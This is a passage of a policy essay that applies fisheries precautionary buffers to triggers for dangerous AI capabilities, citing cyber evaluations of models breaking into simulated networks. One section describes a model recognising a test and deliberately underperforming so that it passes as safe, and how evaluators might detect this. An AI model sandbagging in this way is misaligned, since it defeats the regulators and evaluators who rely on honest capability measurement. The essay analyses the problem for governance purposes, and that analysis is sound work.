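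The delay factor also widens the buffer as an assessment ages. The Pacific council increases σ every year because a fish stock may have grown or shrunk since the last assessment. AI ability mostly goes up, so the main correction is to raise the old score. A model that scored 35 two months ago now counts as 44, which is above the trigger, so the developer has to act or test again. σ should grow too, because nobody knows the exact rate of progress, but there are no data yet to calculate by how much.

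### How quickly tests become outdated

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and the institute could not tell whether their results marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

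The buffer gives less protection if ability doubles faster than the regulator assumes. If the regulator assumes a doubling time of 8 months and sets the trigger at 47, but ability doubles every 4.7 months, a model about to reach the limit has a 15% chance of passing as safe instead of 5%.

The institute also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute has since built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If ability doubles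 every 4.7 months, it more than doubles over that period. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's chief executive had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that testers had switched off its safeguards. Testing without safeguards is right for a capability limit, which concerns what a model can do. The lack of defenders and the head start made the task easier than a real attack.

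Zero Energy could not have served as an early trigger, because the success rate went straight from zero to 100% between models. The institute's shorter tasks have a similar problem. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Such a result shows that a model has passed a certain level of difficulty, but not by how much. To place a trigger at 43% of a limit, evaluators need tasks at many levels of difficulty, including some that no current model can do.

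### Who chooses the numbers, and what happens at the trigger

In US fisheries, scientists estimate σ and a council chooses the accepted risk. For AI, independent evaluators could publish σ, and a body that answers to the public, such as a regulator, could choose the accepted risk. Developers should set neither, because a smaller σ or a higher accepted risk would let them release models sooner. With a σ of 0.3, the trigger is 55 for a risk of 20%, 43 for 5% and 35 for 1%. The regulator should see such figures before it decides, and then justify the level of risk it chose. Otherwise it may pick a convenient trigger first and then calculate the percentage that produces it, as fishery councils could do with P*.

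Tech Policy Press's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* likewise proposes making developers' safety policies part of a regulatory structure, and warns that inaccurate evaluations of catastrophic risk could lead to inadequate safety measures.

The response also has to be ready in advance. FAO advised managers to agree on how to avoid a crisis and on what to do if one occurs unexpectedly. For AI, this means deciding what to do at 43 and what to do if a model already in public use turns out to be at 110. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes combining capability tests, thresholds and safeguards planned in advance. It notes that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted a four-stage emergency framework for AI that resembles those for natural disasters and public health.

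A response modelled on the ICES sliding rule would be gradual. At a score of 43, a developer might have to pay for independent tests and improve its security against theft. As the score rose further, fewer customers would get access, and well before 100 the developer would have to stop making the model more capable. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. Publishing the weights would need its own, lower trigger.

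### Short records and new kinds of model

Fisheries scientists have decades of repeated assessments, while AI developers replace their models within months and outsiders rarely retest the old ones. A short record requires a larger buffer, and statisticians can calculate how much larger. If σ comes from only three estimates, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.92 and the trigger falls from 43 to 29. If σ comes from the pooled results for 20 models, the correction is too small to change the trigger.

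Estimates of a past fish stock usually settle as data accumulate, but a model's ability has no final value for estimates to settle on, because people keep finding better instructions and tools for it. A wider buffer would not solve this problem, so evaluators would have to define ability more precisely, for example as the best result anyone can achieve within a year at a given cost per attempt. They would then have to retest old models to see how far the first scores fell short of that result.

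Past errors may be a poor guide for a new kind of model. The Pacific council doubled σ for stocks with less data, and a regulator could do the same until several teams had tested the model. The doubling would be a judgement, as it is for fish. With σ doubled to 0.6, the trigger would be 26.

A larger σ does not help much if ability jumps during training, because the formula assumes steady growth. Testing at intervals during training works better. Rossberg and colleagues also recommend monitoring supporting indicators, which lie between human pressure and the damage it causes. Computing power could serve as one, since a developer knows before training begins how much it will use. But the World Economic Forum concedes that computing power is not itself harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay below a threshold. Computing power is better suited to deciding when to test than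 to setting the limit.

### Models that hide their ability

A fish stock assessment can be badly wrong when fish avoid the nets, as happened with old shortspine thornyhead. An AI model might similarly recognise a test and deliberately do badly. This would be worse than fish avoiding nets, because the model could adapt to each new test.

Suppose three teams rate a model at 19, 20 and 21, but it is deliberately underperforming and its true ability is 80. The teams agree closely, so σ is 0.05 and the formula sets the trigger at 65. The model passes and reaches the limit two months later. It would still have passed if the teams had used the pooled σ of 0.3. A buffer based on disagreement does not cover an error that all the tests share, and data from models that did not deliberately underperform cannot show how large this error can be.

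Regulators should therefore stop using the formula for any model that may be holding back, until evaluators can rule this out by other means. One way to check the evaluators' methods is to train a model to hide an ability that its makers have already measured, then ask a separate team to find it. Like a management strategy evaluation, this would test the methods against a known truth. If the team regularly finds the hidden ability, its results for other models deserve more trust, though a more capable model may hide things better than the test model.

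Until then, the starting assumption should be cautious. Rosenberg and Restrepo recommended assuming that a stock does not compensate for its losses by becoming more productive. The equivalent for AI is to assume that a model has a dangerous ability if it shows signs of underperforming.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Many overfished stocks recover if boats stop fishing, so managers can correct some of their mistakes. Rossberg and colleagues based their limits on recovery. They would let an ecosystem change only as far as it could still return to its natural range within an acceptable average time if all human pressure stopped. The acceptable time is a choice for society, and they suggest no more than about 30 years, a human generation. One of their examples is the share, by weight, of large fish in North Sea survey catches. In simulations, recovery from a share of about 25% took 35 to 40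 years, and they considered 30% a reasonable minimum.

A regulator could sort AI harms in the same way. If a company can restore its network from backups within weeks, a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model may be tolerable. But nobody can undo deaths or recall stolen weights, so for such harms 5% is far too high. If ten models are on course to reach the limit by the time anyone acts, and the test errors are independent, a 5% chance of missing each model means a 40% chance that at least one passes as safe.

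Lowering the accepted risk to 0.1% moves the trigger only from 43 to 28, but the calculation then depends on the far end of the error distribution, where there are hardly any data. If the true σ is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the risk is 1%, ten times the intended level. A larger buffer is still worth having for irreversible harms, but developers also need safeguards that do not depend on the estimate, such as protecting the weights of every advanced model as if it had already crossed the limit.

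### The cost of false alarms

A model with a true ability of 40 will reach 57 three months later, well below the limit, but testers still have a 40% chance of rating it at 43 or higher and setting off the trigger. For a model at 30, the chance is 11%. When the trigger is set off this way, the developer loses revenue and customers wait for a product that was safe.

In *A Response to Carl Walters*, Cochrane shares the concern that fisheries managers often take risk aversion to unnecessary extremes, which harms fishers. Uncaught fish can at least grow and breed, whereas delaying an AI model brings no such return, although it does give people time to improve safeguards. In cybersecurity, delaying a model over a false alarm can even reduce safety, because the models that help attackers also help defenders find and repair flaws.

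A less demanding first response would reduce these burdens. At 43, the developer might only have to run a deeper test. If that test halved σ to 0.15 but took an extra month, the trigger for more demanding measures would be 49. The gain is modest because the extra month offsets part of the benefit of the better test.

Several corrections together can make the trigger too low to use. With a σ of 0.6, a total delay of six months and first scores that typically need multiplying by 1.5, the trigger for an uncorrected score is 12. Developers would have to act more than 14 months before the model was expected to reach the limit, and many models already in use might be above the trigger. A regulator would then do better to require basic safeguards for all advanced models and spend its money on improving the tests.

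### The objection of false precision

Critics could object that 43 looks like a measurement but is calculated from guesses. Nobody has measured σ for dangerous abilities in the way described here, the rate of progress keeps changing, and experts must place the limit without a record of past catastrophes. If their placement of the limit has its own σ of 0.3, the combined σ is 0.42 and the trigger falls to 35, but this second σ would be another guess. The ICES buffers of 1998 had the same weakness. According to the World Economic Forum, carbon markets also took years to calibrate, and governments issued too many permits at first.

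However, a developer that calls its margin "appropriate" has to make the same guesses, and outsiders cannot see them. A formula lets outsiders check each guess against later results. With a σ of 0.3 and no correction for bias, only about one model in twenty should turn out to be more than 1.64 times as capable as its first scores indicated. If five of the next ten models exceed that factor, that combination is clearly wrong.

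The regulator can also publish the trigger as a range. If σ is between 0.2 and 0.5 and ability doubles every four to eight months, the trigger is between 26 and 55. Using the lower end until the evidence improves would give developers a reason to support better testing, because reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the trigger from 26 to 43 if ability doubles every four months.
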